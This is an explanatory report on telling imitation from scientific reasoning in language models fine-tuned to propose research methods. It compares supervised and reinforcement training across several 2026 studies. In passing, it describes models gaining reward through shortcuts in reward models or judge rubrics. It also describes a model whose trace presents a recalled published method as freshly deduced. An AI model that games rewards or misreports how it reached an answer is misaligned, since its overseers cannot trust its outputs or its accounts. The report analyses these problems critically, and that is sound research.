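# Telling imitation from scientific reasoning in fine-tuned language models

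## What the question asks, and how such models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a program picks each token using those probabilities. Researchers can train such a model further on scientific papers so that, given a description of a research problem, it proposes a method for solving it. The model may learn which methods usually go with which problems. It may also learn why a method solves a problem, and therefore when the method would stop working. Both kinds of learning can produce the same answers on familiar problems, so good answers to those problems do not show which kind has taken place.

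In *MoRI*, Gu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a training method meant to help a model generalise the "cognitive pattern" of deducing feasible solutions from motivations and get past "surface-level imitation of context-method correlations". The context is the research topic, background, earlier work and constraints given to the model. The method is the procedure the model proposes. The motivation, which lies between them, is the gap in earlier work and the principle that guides the new solution. A context-method correlation is a tendency in the training papers for certain contexts to appear with certain methods, whatever the reason.

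Gu and colleagues link this contrast to two ways of training. They say supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning moves it from "text mimicry" to "scientific logic", meaning the reasons a method suits a problem. Judging that claim requires knowing what each kind of training does to a model.

### How the training works

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example of a base model prompted with a question about the capital of France. The model may well have learned the answer, but it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy because it is extending the pattern. Most of a fine-tuned model's knowledge of any science comes from the base model's training, so fine-tuning on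 papers always builds on what the model has already learned.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and changes its weights so that the desired answer becomes more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = − average over examples (x, y) of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

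Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt and y for the example answer. π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model assigns to the t-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. As Lambert explains, the base model was trained with the same formula. SFT uses different data and usually leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

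For a model that proposes research methods, x is the context and y is the method section of a published paper, so the sum runs over the words of the method section. Anything in the context that helps predict those words will lower the loss, whether or not it is the reason the method worked.

Many training sets now put a reasoning trace, meaning intermediate text that works towards the answer, before the answer. Yu and colleagues write that training on long traces makes a model capture "genuine problem-solving mechanics" rather than surface correlations, which is nearly the opposite of Gu and colleagues' view of SFT. But Yu and colleagues say this while defining the method and offer no experiment to support it. Elsewhere in their survey, they list severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of standard SFT.

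In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own complete outputs, called rollouts, so it doesn't need an example answer to copy. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical result, a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer) or another language model acting as a judge. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert writes that RL from human feedback differs from SFT in that its training signal applies to the whole response rather than to each next token, and also steers the model away from some responses.

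Gu and colleagues use a form of RL named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of G outputs, the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each output i receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four rollouts earn the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two outputs above the average and lowers it in the two below. To keep each update small, GRPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. Here A is the advantage, ρ is the output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and clip keeps ρ within ε, a small number, of 1. When an output has a positive advantage, raising its probability therefore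 stops increasing the objective once that probability has grown by the fraction ε. The usual version also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy of itself.

Under this formula, GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A good method that never appears in the rollouts is also not directly reinforced.

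Few models receive only one kind of training. Gu and colleagues use SFT and then RL. According to Lambert, some recent large models start with general SFT, followed by further SFT and extensive RL to train a specialist model in each area, and the specialists are then merged into a single model. So a comparison of SFT with RL often compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

### An example: scarce labels

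Suppose that a model learns from 100 papers on image classification. In all of them labels are scarce, because experts must label each image by hand, and in all of them the proposed method is pseudo-labelling. This method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the few labelled images.
2. Let it guess labels for the unlabelled ones.
3. Keep the guesses it is most confident about.
4. Train again on the larger set.

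In all 100 papers, unlabelled images are plentiful.

Now the model receives a new problem, a rare disease for which a hospital has 40 labelled scans and only 60 unlabelled ones. Labels are scarce, as before, but the benefit of pseudo-labelling comes from having many unlabelled images, which the hospital lacks. A model that follows the correlation still proposes pseudo-labelling, while one that follows the logic proposes something else, perhaps starting from a network already trained on related scans.

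The two models would give the same answer on another paper like the 100 training papers, and those papers cannot distinguish the models because the amount of unlabelled data never varies in them. However, a fine-tuned language model has other sources of information. Some of the papers may mention in passing that the method relies on abundant images, and the base model has probably read explanations of pseudo-labelling elsewhere. So a model could answer the new problem correctly even though no training paper resembles it, and it could also have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

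In this example, "labels are scarce" is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not (or not fully) what makes it right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers controlled for position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance.

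The usual test would have missed this because it splits the data at random into training and test sets, so any cue that holds in the training set also holds in the test set. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data, such as the star where a moon should be or the hospital with 60 unlabelled scans.

We can distinguish imitation from scientific logic by what a model would do when the cue and the reason do not occur together. Such cases may never appear in the training data, and someone has to choose them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no learned function can generalise to every possible distribution, and that researchers rarely specify which ones they have in mind. For pseudo-labelling, the relevant changes are those that affect whether the method works. For example,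 unlabelled data might be scarce or come from a different kind of scanner, or the first classifier might guess no better than chance. One correct answer is weak evidence of scientific reasoning, since a model can also avoid pseudo-labelling for a bad reason.

It is sometimes reasonable to rely on a correlation. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but the phase of the moon affects both, so a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. If labs with scarce labels always had plenty of unlabelled data, the correlation in the 100 papers would work well enough for them.

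### Behaviour, process and mechanism

The phrase "cognitive pattern" can carry three different claims, and writers often run them together:

- the model behaves correctly on new cases;
- it gets to its answers in the way a human scientist would;
- some mechanism inside it represents the rule.

Bell and Wang found a similar mixture when they examined 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations, meaning correlations that a model ought not to use. In statistics, the word means that a relationship is not causal, but only 12 of the papers appealed to causality. The largest group was the 126 papers in which researchers objected that such correlations fail to generalise, while 53 papers cited the objection that a human would not use them. Others cited relevance or harm, and a paper could count in more than one group. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest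 X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed between hospitals. One could object that the network will fail at a new hospital, or that no physician would diagnose this way. Only the first objection is about behaviour, and researchers can test it with data from new hospitals.

Correct behaviour does not imply the other two claims. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, "Blockhead", that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A table with an entry for our hospital would give the right advice about pseudo-labelling without containing any rule. A mechanism can also represent a rule without being human-like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a small network that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock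 face with 113 hours. The network turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric formulas. It got sums it had never seen right, though hardly anyone would add that way.

The claim about a human-like process is the hardest to test for scientific work. Bell and Wang argue that it assumes a stable account of how humans perform the task. Papers seldom record how their authors arrived at a method, so Gu and colleagues had another language model reconstruct the reasoning backwards from the published result. A model trained on such reconstructions may write like a scientist thinking aloud, but this alone does not show that the written steps produced the answer, or that any scientist took them.

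### Memorising, and matters of degree

Learning a shortcut is also different from memorising. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, gives the most common definition, under which a model memorises when it reproduces a sequence from its training data word for word. A model that had only memorised the 100 papers could recite their method sections but could not suggest a method for paper 101. Geirhos and colleagues would class its rule as overfitting, because it solves the training cases but fails even on new cases of the same kind. A shortcut solves those new cases and fails only when the cases change systematically. An ordinary held-out test can therefore expose pure memorising but will miss a shortcut. Searching the outputs for copied passages does not help either, because a model can propose pseudo-labelling for the wrong reason in entirely new wording.

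Even wording that matches a paper may not have been copied from it, because some phrases are so common in scientific prose that a model would produce them without having seen the paper. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this by comparing the probability of a continuation after its original opening with how common the continuation is in general. In a small experiment with several models trained for the purpose, the measure's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with those of an established measure that takes much more computation.

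Memorising does not rule out understanding, since a student may know a proof by heart and also see why it holds. But it can occur alongside shortcuts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models trained on two sets of human preferences memorised features of how the data was produced, such as which language model had written a response. Those features reveal little about what people prefer in general. This is a practical worry for RL, because a model trained against such a reward model can get its reward through the same shortcut.

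The boundary between imitation and reasoning is not sharp. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, memorising includes piecing together passages that partly overlap, and the balance between memorising and generalising varies from task to task. Beckmann and Queloz likewise find that rules and rough heuristics coexist within one model. They describe a network, trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, that kept an internal record of the board for most of a game but seemed to rely on it less in the last few moves. The researchers who observed this suspected that simpler heuristics had become more efficient by then. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task rather than whether language models as a class understand.

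The same holds for a model that proposes methods. Its proposals may depend on how much unlabelled data there is but not on where the data came from, in which case it has part of the logic. Its proposals may also vary between rollouts. If it proposes pseudo-labelling in 95 of 100 rollouts when unlabelled scans are plentiful, and still in 40 of 100 when there are only 60 scans, the shortage has changed its answers, but not reliably.

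## Models trained to propose research methods

In 2023 Wang, Downey and colleagues described *SciMON*, a system that writes research ideas about language processing from a description of a problem and its background. Their fine-tuned model tended to copy phrases from the context into its ideas, so they added a training term that discouraged copying. A reader can detect such copying by comparing an idea with its context, but a context-method correlation leaves no such sign in the wording.

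Several studies from 2026 try to train models to go beyond this second kind of imitation. All of them teach the model to write a reasoning trace before its answer, and most then apply RL.

### Traces written with the answer in view

Gu and colleagues took their material from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A language model extracted the context, motivation and method section from each paper. It also rewrote formulas as ordinary prose so that the model being trained would not fit to arbitrary symbols.

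Gu and colleagues rebuilt the missing reasoning traces in two steps. One model wrote out reasoning about the context alone. A second model, given the published method, then rewrote that reasoning so that it ended at the method.

In the example of scarce labels, if the published method is pseudo-labelling, the rewritten trace will justify pseudo-labelling. It may include the real reason, that unlabelled images are plentiful, or it may only mention that labels are scarce. The procedure doesn't check which, and no trace ends with the conclusion that the method would fail.

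In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) worked in much the same way. They gave the language model GPT-4o a paper's goal, its constraints and its published method, and asked for the thought that would have come before each step. They told GPT-4o to use forward-looking phrases such as "I need to" and not to rationalise after the fact, although it already had the outcome.

Gu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in two stages. SFT first taught it to write a motivation from a context and, as a separate task, to write a trace and a method from a context. RL then used about 2,000 contexts that the model had not seen during SFT. For each one, the model received the context and the paper's own motivation, and wrote 16 rollouts, each with a trace and a method. When the finished model gets a new problem, it must write the motivation itself before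 writing the trace and the method.

So RL directly trains only the step from motivation to method. Gu and colleagues define the motivation to include the principles and general direction of the solution. For the hospital with 40 labelled scans, the motivation would include the decision to use unlabelled data, which a model that follows the correlation gets wrong. SFT trains that decision. RL changes the same weights and may affect the decision indirectly, but no reward depends on it.

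### Rewards for matching a published paper

No program can check whether a proposed research method would work, so Gu and colleagues use a two-part reward based on how closely the proposed method matches what the paper's authors did.

The first part, which they call entropy-aware information gain, measures how much the trace helps to predict the published method. A fixed copy of the SFT model reads the published method and computes its uncertainty (entropy) about each token. The calculation keeps only the most uncertain quarter of the tokens. The aim is to skip stock phrases and keep the names of algorithms and other technical details. For each token kept, the gain is

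gₜ(z) = log π_θ(y*ₜ | x, m, z, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁) − log π_SFT(y*ₜ | x, m, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context, m the motivation, z the model's trace and y* the published method. π_θ is the model in training and π_SFT is the fixed copy, which isn't given the trace. If a token has probability 0.02 without the trace and 0.10 with it, that token's gain is log 5, or about 1.6. The information gain of a trace is the average gain over all the tokens kept.

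The second part, contrastive semantic gain, compares the method that the model wrote, ŷ, with the published one:

Δ = cos(E(ŷ), E(y*)) − cos(E(x, m), E(y*))

E is an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The subtraction is there so that a rollout gets no credit for restating the context and motivation.

Gu and colleagues then convert each gain into a score of 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. An average information gain of 1.6 scores 0.8, for example, and a semantic gain of 0.1 or more scores 1. The total reward is

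R = α(z) × valid × (0.3 × information score + 0.7 × semantic score)

The factor "valid" is 0 if the trace is shorter than 1,000 characters or contains headings that belong in the method section, and 1 otherwise. The factor α(z) lowers the reward of traces shorter than the SFT model's average. A trace of half that length keeps 75% of its reward.

Both subtracted terms are the same for every rollout of a given prompt. GRPO compares only rollouts of the same prompt, so the subtractions affect only where the score thresholds fall. A rollout scores well when its trace makes the published method predictable and its own method resembles the published one. Suppose ICLR papers about scarce labels nearly always use pseudo-labelling. Then a trace that names pseudo-labelling will tend to score well on both counts, whatever reasons it gives, and a sound argument for a different workable method will score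 badly. Good reasons can still help, since mentioning abundant images may make more of the method's details predictable. But a rollout can score well without them, and RL on this reward could strengthen a correlation between context and method as easily as weaken it.

The test used 83 papers published in late 2025. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each proposed method from 1 to 5 for novelty, technical rigour and feasibility. The mean score was 2.99 for a model trained only with SFT, 3.19 for MoRI and 3.58 for the papers' own methods. The SFT model was trained on all 8,000 training examples, while MoRI used half of them for SFT and about 2,000 more for RL, so MoRI's higher score did not come from training on more papers.

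RL closed about a third of the gap between SFT and the real papers. Rigour rose most, from 2.87 to 3.16. Feasibility, the score that comes closest to measuring whether a method would work, rose only from 3.02 to 3.11. Gu and colleagues give no margins of error for these means, and with 83 papers a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

They also say that their analysis of training confirms "robust reasoning patterns rather than shortcuts". The evidence consists of curves of reward and trace length during training, and scores for versions that lack one component. Without the length factor the traces shrank, and after 100 training steps the mean score was 3.05 instead of 3.15. With the information gain as the only reward, the traces grew until they turned into gibberish, and the mean fell to 2.51.

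These are useful results about training, but Gu and colleagues use "shortcut" differently than this report does, to mean a model that collects reward while skipping the reasoning. A model that always proposes pseudo-labelling when labels are scarce could still write a long, orderly trace every time. Trace length also depends heavily on the reward formula. Without the length factor, information gain alone produced the shortest traces of any version. With the length factor, traces grew out of control.

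One output that Gu and colleagues print suggests recall. The problem was to use plans to improve the reasoning of language models, and the model proposed a method named LEPA, short for "Learning via Episodic Plan Abstraction". *Learning to Plan Before Answering*, a paper at ICLR 2025, had already introduced a method for the same problem with the same central idea, also named LEPA. The training data came from ICLR 2024 and 2025, so it probably included that paper. The model's trace nevertheless presents the method as deduced, step by step, from a gap in earlier work.

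A larger study also rewarded similarity to published work. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of two earlier papers and asked it to predict the central idea of a later paper that builds on both. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,335 language-processing papers from before July 2023 and tested it on 7,504 later papers from many fields. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real idea.

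The untrained model averaged 4.75. SFT on the real ideas raised the average to 5.01, or to 5.05 when a rationale written by a much larger model preceded each idea. RL with the similarity score as the reward raised it to 5.97. The order was the same on the 5,294 test cases in which neither earlier paper had appeared in training, where the two kinds of SFT averaged 5.10 and 5.11 and RL averaged 6.11.

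The rationales therefore added almost nothing to SFT, while RL added a good deal. But the RL reward used the same criterion as the test, scored by a different version of Gemini, so RL trained the model directly on what the test measured. SFT raised the probability of particular sentences. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also 20 times lower than in Kumbhar and colleagues' SFT, and this may have limited what SFT could achieve.

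He-Yueya and colleagues conclude from the results in other fields that the model "learns a generalizable mechanism for combining disparate ideas". It may have, but it could also have learned a simpler rule that would carry over to any field, such as "apply the technique of one paper to the problem of the other". A language model selected the two earlier papers for each case because the later paper had combined them fruitfully, so combining them was the right thing to do in every training and test case. Such a rule was therefore never penalised for combining two ideas that do not belong together. Even after RL, the average score is around the level that the scoring guide describes as partial overlap, with at least one core mechanism missing or an assumption out of line.

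### Rewards for the trace itself

Kumbhar and colleagues do more than the other studies to find out whether the traces matter. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, using 4,990 papers from physics, computer science, mathematics, artificial intelligence, electrical engineering and biology. Each model receives a research goal and a list of constraints, then alternates between writing a short trace and writing a step of the method.

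There were four training conditions: SFT on the steps only, SFT on traces and steps, RL on the steps only, and CoGTRL, which starts from the model with SFT on traces and applies RL to traces and steps together. The test covered 50 papers on artificial intelligence and 50 on materials science, which was not among the six fields in the SFT data. Two language models with web search scored the steps, without the traces, on six criteria, using a scale that runs to 100.

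| Training | Llama, AI | Llama, materials | Qwen, AI | Qwen, materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| SFT, steps only | 42.4 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| SFT, traces and steps | 45.8 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| RL, steps only | 48.5 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CoGTRL | 52.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.2 |

Both RL conditions beat both SFT conditions in every column, and traces helped under both SFT and RL. The gains also carried over to materials science. CoGTRL's advantage over RL on steps was larger in materials science than in artificial intelligence for Llama, and slightly smaller for Qwen.

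Some of that advantage may come from the prompts. The prompt for models that write traces asks for explicit pass/fail checks in every step, unlike the prompt for models that write only steps. The published scoring instructions give credit for explicit acceptance criteria, so a habit of adding checks would raise scores in any field without a better understanding of materials.

The position of the traces also matters. When the CoGTRL models wrote all their traces before any of the steps, they scored 48.2 and 49.3 with Llama, and 47.0 and 49.5 with Qwen, slightly below RL with no traces at all. If the traces worked out why a method suits the problem, one would expect them to help somewhat even when written first. They seem to help by preparing the very next step.

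#### How the reward treats a trace

A language model, o3-mini, scores the steps and the traces separately during training. With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

R = R_step + 0.5 × R_uplift + 0.1 × R_format

R_uplift = R_step × σ(R_trace − 0.6), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Kumbhar and colleagues designed the uplift term to favour traces that are "causally useful" for the steps. As the trace score goes from 0 to 1, σ goes from about 0.35 to 0.60. For a given set of steps, the best possible trace is therefore rewarded only about 10% more than the worst one, ignoring format. The formula also multiplies two scores without comparing the steps with those the model would have written without the trace, so a good trace next to good steps gets the full uplift even if the steps did not need it. However, scores fell by 2 to 4 points when Kumbhar and colleagues removed the term.

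#### Taking the traces away

In another test, the finished CoGTRL models wrote their steps without traces. The scores fell to 49.5 and 51.1 for Llama, and to 47.7 and 52.1 for Qwen. CoGTRL had led RL on steps alone by 3 to 5 points with traces, but led by only 0.4 to 2 points without them, with a standard deviation of about 1 point on each score. Most of what CoGTRL adds therefore appears only when the model writes the traces out. This is consistent with the model using the traces, but also with a model doing worse when it has to leave the format it was trained in.

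The most direct test measures the probability a CoGTRL model assigns to steps it has already written when they follow their original trace, no trace, or a trace from a different problem in the same field. For Llama on the artificial intelligence papers, the geometric mean probability per token was 0.63 with the original trace, 0.53 with no trace and 0.47 with the mismatched trace. The order was the same for Qwen and for materials science.

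Suppose a trace for the hospital reads "labels are scarce, so we need pseudo-labelling", and the next step tells the researchers to train a classifier on the 40 labelled scans and use it to guess the labels of the other 60. The words of that step are easy to predict with the trace, because it names the method, and harder to predict without it. They are harder still to predict after a trace about speech recognition, which makes other words more likely. These differences would appear even though the first trace gives a bad reason for using pseudo-labelling at a hospital with so few unlabelled scans.

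The comparison therefore shows that the steps depend on the trace, although a model could write traces that have no effect on what follows. It does not show that the trace is valid. The matched trace was bound to have an advantage because the model wrote these steps after reading it. Testing whether the content of the reasoning matters would require changing the reason while keeping the topic the same. Experiments with corrupted traces come closer to doing this.

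The printed outputs are mixed in this respect. One problem is to design a rubbery material that repairs itself under infrared light. Adding more light-absorbing particles improves heating, but the particles may clump and weaken the material. The CoGTRL model proposes varying the amount of particles and how they are added, and checking how evenly they spread. These steps address a real reason why one design would work and another fail.

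Another problem concerns realistic laser scans for self-driving cars. In one trace, the model writes that "we must optimize the computational resources and parallelization of the algorithm" to make the method practical. This restates a goal and gives no reason for choosing one algorithm over another. A later step requires a "90%+ accuracy reduction in robustness loss", a phrase with no clear meaning. The expert who compared the outputs still ranked this output first because it addressed almost every constraint.

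### What supervised training did on its own

The scores in these studies suggest that SFT generalised to some extent. In Kumbhar and colleagues' test, SFT on steps alone added 3.3 points for Llama in materials science. In He-Yueya and colleagues' test, SFT raised similarity in physics from 4.82 to 5.27, a larger gain than in language processing, the field of the training papers, where similarity rose from 4.50 to 4.75. Learning only which methods go with which problems in language processing would have helped little in physics. The model may have learned how research ideas are usually phrased, or what two papers typically contribute to a third. These patterns are more general, but a model could learn either without knowing why a method works.

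SFT made the models much worse at other tasks. Kumbhar and colleagues ran them on six general tests of mathematics, science, programming and knowledge. Llama averaged 21.1 before training, 13.1 after SFT on steps and 10.4 after SFT on traces and steps. Qwen averaged 32.0 before training, and 20.0 and 22.5 after the same two kinds of SFT. After CoGTRL, Llama averaged 21.4 and Qwen 33.3, both slightly higher than before training.

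These results are weaker evidence than they appear that SFT replaces reasoning with imitation and RL preserves it, because CoGTRL starts from the model with SFT on traces. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama scored 40.2 before training, 6.3 after SFT on traces and 38.4 after CoGTRL. The RL stage consisted of 200 steps of practice in writing research plans, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model, so it is unlikely to have taught programming again from scratch. More likely, the ability had survived and SFT had changed how the model responded, for instance by making it write thoughts and steps where a test expected code. If so, a low score after SFT is a poor measure of whether the model can still reason. SFT also used a learning rate 20 times higher than RL did, so the two stages differ in more than their objectives.

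Yang and Bing (2026), in *MOOSE-Star*, use only supervised training and reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Gu and colleagues. They split forming a hypothesis into two tasks. In the first, the model reads a research question and its background, then picks from 15 papers the one that inspired the real authors. In the second, it receives the right paper and writes the next part of the hypothesis. They processed 108,717 papers, mostly from biology, chemistry, medicine and psychology, and tested on papers from October 2025, after the training period.

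Their training data came from a larger model that made many attempts at each task. They kept the successful attempts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. This is SFT, since the model learns from fixed examples, but keeping only the successes resembles rewarding them. Only about a quarter of the larger model's attempts at picking the right paper succeeded.

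The smaller model's accuracy at picking papers rose from 28.4% to 54.4%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 54.9%. Guessing would give 6.7%. Accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in training data. Yang and Bing suggest that the model is "not merely memorizing seen connections" but is acquiring a general "logic of discovery".

The result on later papers rules out plain memorising. Yang and Bing also tested for one shortcut. In the ordinary test, some of the wrong candidates resemble the right paper, so a model could look for a cluster of related papers and choose from it. They replaced the similar wrong candidates with a cluster of papers from a different research question and filled the remaining places with random papers. Accuracy was 77.7%, almost the same as the 78.6% with random papers only, so the model evidently wasn't choosing by cluster.

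That check doesn't test whether the model relies on correlations between contexts and methods. A model would ignore the irrelevant cluster and pick the right paper if it had learned which techniques researchers in a field usually borrow for which problems. The task requires something very similar, the idea that goes with a given background. Yang and Bing themselves suspect that success at picking papers depends largely on associations already present in the base model.

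Writing the hypothesis depends more on working out how the borrowed idea solves the problem, and supervised training helped less with this task. It raised the score from 4.05 to 4.68 out of 12, and to 5.02 when the model trained on both tasks together. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 7.82. The score measures how much of the published hypothesis the answer recovers, so a different but equally good hypothesis would score badly.

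To make the model robust to imperfect search results, Yang and Bing sometimes replaced the right paper with a similar one and still trained the model to reach the published hypothesis. This is sensible for a search system, but it rewards the model for giving the same answer even when a relevant fact has changed, and a model that understands its reasons should change its answer in that case.

### What the judges could see

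Nearly all the scores for proposed methods and ideas come from language models acting as judges. Gu and colleagues publish their judge's full instructions. The judge receives a briefing on related work and the text of the proposed method, but not the research context. It can therefore assess whether pseudo-labelling is sound in general, but not whether it suits a hospital with only 60 unlabelled scans, unless the proposal mentions that number. The instructions also tell the judge to assume a competent implementation where a proposal omits standard details, which gives the model credit for knowledge it hasn't shown. Kumbhar and colleagues' scoring instructions are better suited to telling imitation from reasoning, because they include the goal and constraints and give credit only when a concrete action addresses a constraint.

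Human ratings would carry more weight than language models' scores, but the human raters in these studies did not rate the output of any model trained only with SFT, so the finding that RL beats SFT at proposing methods or ideas rests on the language models' scores. Gu and colleagues asked three researchers with PhD-level training to rate 60 proposals, 15 each from MoRI, GPT-4o, an automated research system named AI-Scientist-V2 and real papers. Kumbhar and colleagues asked four graduate students to compare CoGTRL with the untrained model and with RL on steps, and the students preferred CoGTRL in 71% of the comparisons. In He-Yueya and colleagues' study, two PhD students compared the RL model with the untrained one.

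Gu and colleagues defend their judge by citing its correlation of 0.715 with the human ratings. But the 60 proposals differed widely in quality, with average human ratings ranging from 1.75 for GPT-4o to 3.29 for the real papers. A judge can agree with people about differences that large and still be unreliable about the 0.2 points that separate MoRI from SFT.

A further difficulty is that training and evaluation can share criteria. CoGTRL uses the same six criteria for the reward and the final evaluation, and GIANTS uses the same similarity scale for both. Both studies used a different judge for the test, which protects against a model that exploits the quirks of one judge but not against one that has learned to write whatever meets the criteria. MoRI has less of this problem because its reward measures closeness to the published method, while its test scores novelty, rigour and feasibility.

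Kumbhar and colleagues also scored the proposals on a second set of criteria, not used in training. CoGTRL again had the highest overall scores, 2.5 to 6.2 points above RL on steps, so the gains are less likely to be an artefact of one rubric. The two judges' scores sometimes differed sharply, though. For the significance of Llama's proposals, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 67.9 to RL on steps and 46.5 to CoGTRL, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 gave 64.3 and 65.5. This comparison did not include SFT either.

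The trained models have only 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger ones. In Kumbhar and colleagues' main comparison, Llama with CoGTRL scored 52.6 on artificial intelligence, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.9 with no special training for the task. A larger model that has already learned a lot about why methods work might use that knowledge after SFT, whereas a small one has to rely on patterns in its training examples. But the larger model might equally have absorbed more of the correlations.

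Gu and colleagues and Kumbhar and colleagues both acknowledge that a score assigned by a language model cannot replace an experiment. But even perfect scoring would not show whether a model is reasoning or imitating, because the test problems come from published papers, in which the method suited the researchers' situation. None of these studies changes the one fact on which a problem's usual method depends and checks whether the model proposes something else.

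## Why copying demonstrations need not teach the reasoning behind them

The case against supervised fine-tuning also rests on a theoretical argument, which Verma (2026) puts in popular form in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*: "Imitation copies the answer key." Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which an expert searched, found the results thin and searched again before answering. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma's explanation is that examples can show what searching looks like, but no set of examples can cover every situation in which a second search is worthwhile.

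No training set covers every situation, in SFT or in RL, and models often handle cases they have never seen. Gaps in the demonstrations are therefore not enough to explain why a model would fail to learn the reasoning behind them. We also need a reason why a model that learns from demonstrations would generalise in the wrong way.

### Two rules that fit the same papers

In the earlier example, 100 papers all use pseudo-labelling. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the choice of method as a single prediction. One predictor uses only the cue that labels are scarce. The other follows the rule and also checks whether unlabelled images are plentiful. If they are not, it predicts starting from an already trained network.

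Both predictors can reach a loss of 0 by giving pseudo-labelling a probability of 1 on all 100 papers. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then also 0, so more training on these papers would not move a model from the cue to the rule.

Now suppose that in 5 of the 100 papers unlabelled images are scarce too, and the researchers start from an already trained network. The cue is the same in all 100 papers, so the best predictor that uses only the cue gives pseudo-labelling a probability of 0.95 and the alternative 0.05. Its average loss is

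−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199 nats per example

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.) The rule still has a loss of 0, so SFT now favours it.

The preference may be weak in practice. If a method section has 500 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat each, the choice of method accounts for about 0.04% of the total loss. A model could also reach zero loss by following the cue and memorising the five exceptions. It would then have the same training loss as a model that had learned the rule, but the two would differ on new exceptions.

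Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a more general result for a model that learns to find paths through a network of points. They assume that each step depends only on the model's current position and its target. At the lowest possible SFT loss, the model takes each step as often as the training paths took it from the same position towards the same target. If a position and target never occur together in training, the loss is the same whatever the model does there. The hospital with 60 unlabelled scans is an example.

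The proof allows any function of position and target, so what the model learns about one combination need not affect another. A real network uses the same weights for every input and will generalise to new combinations in some way. The theorem shows only that the loss does not determine how, so the network may still generalise well.

Another difficulty arises when a problem has several good answers. A lab with few labels might reasonably use pseudo-labelling, start from a trained network or pay for more labels, and it may choose among these out of habit. SFT trains a model to reproduce how often labs choose each option. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume only that the standard of correctness belongs to a known, limited set R of possible standards. They prove that maximising likelihood can then fail to learn to answer correctly. A different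 learner, given the same demonstrations, comes within ε of a perfect demonstrator's accuracy after a number of examples proportional to log|R| / ε.

Demonstrations can therefore contain enough information for a model to learn what makes an answer correct, even when copying them fails. But the guarantee covers only new questions from the same distribution as the training questions, so a model could still learn a shortcut that fails when the questions change.

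### Cues that accompany an expert's choice

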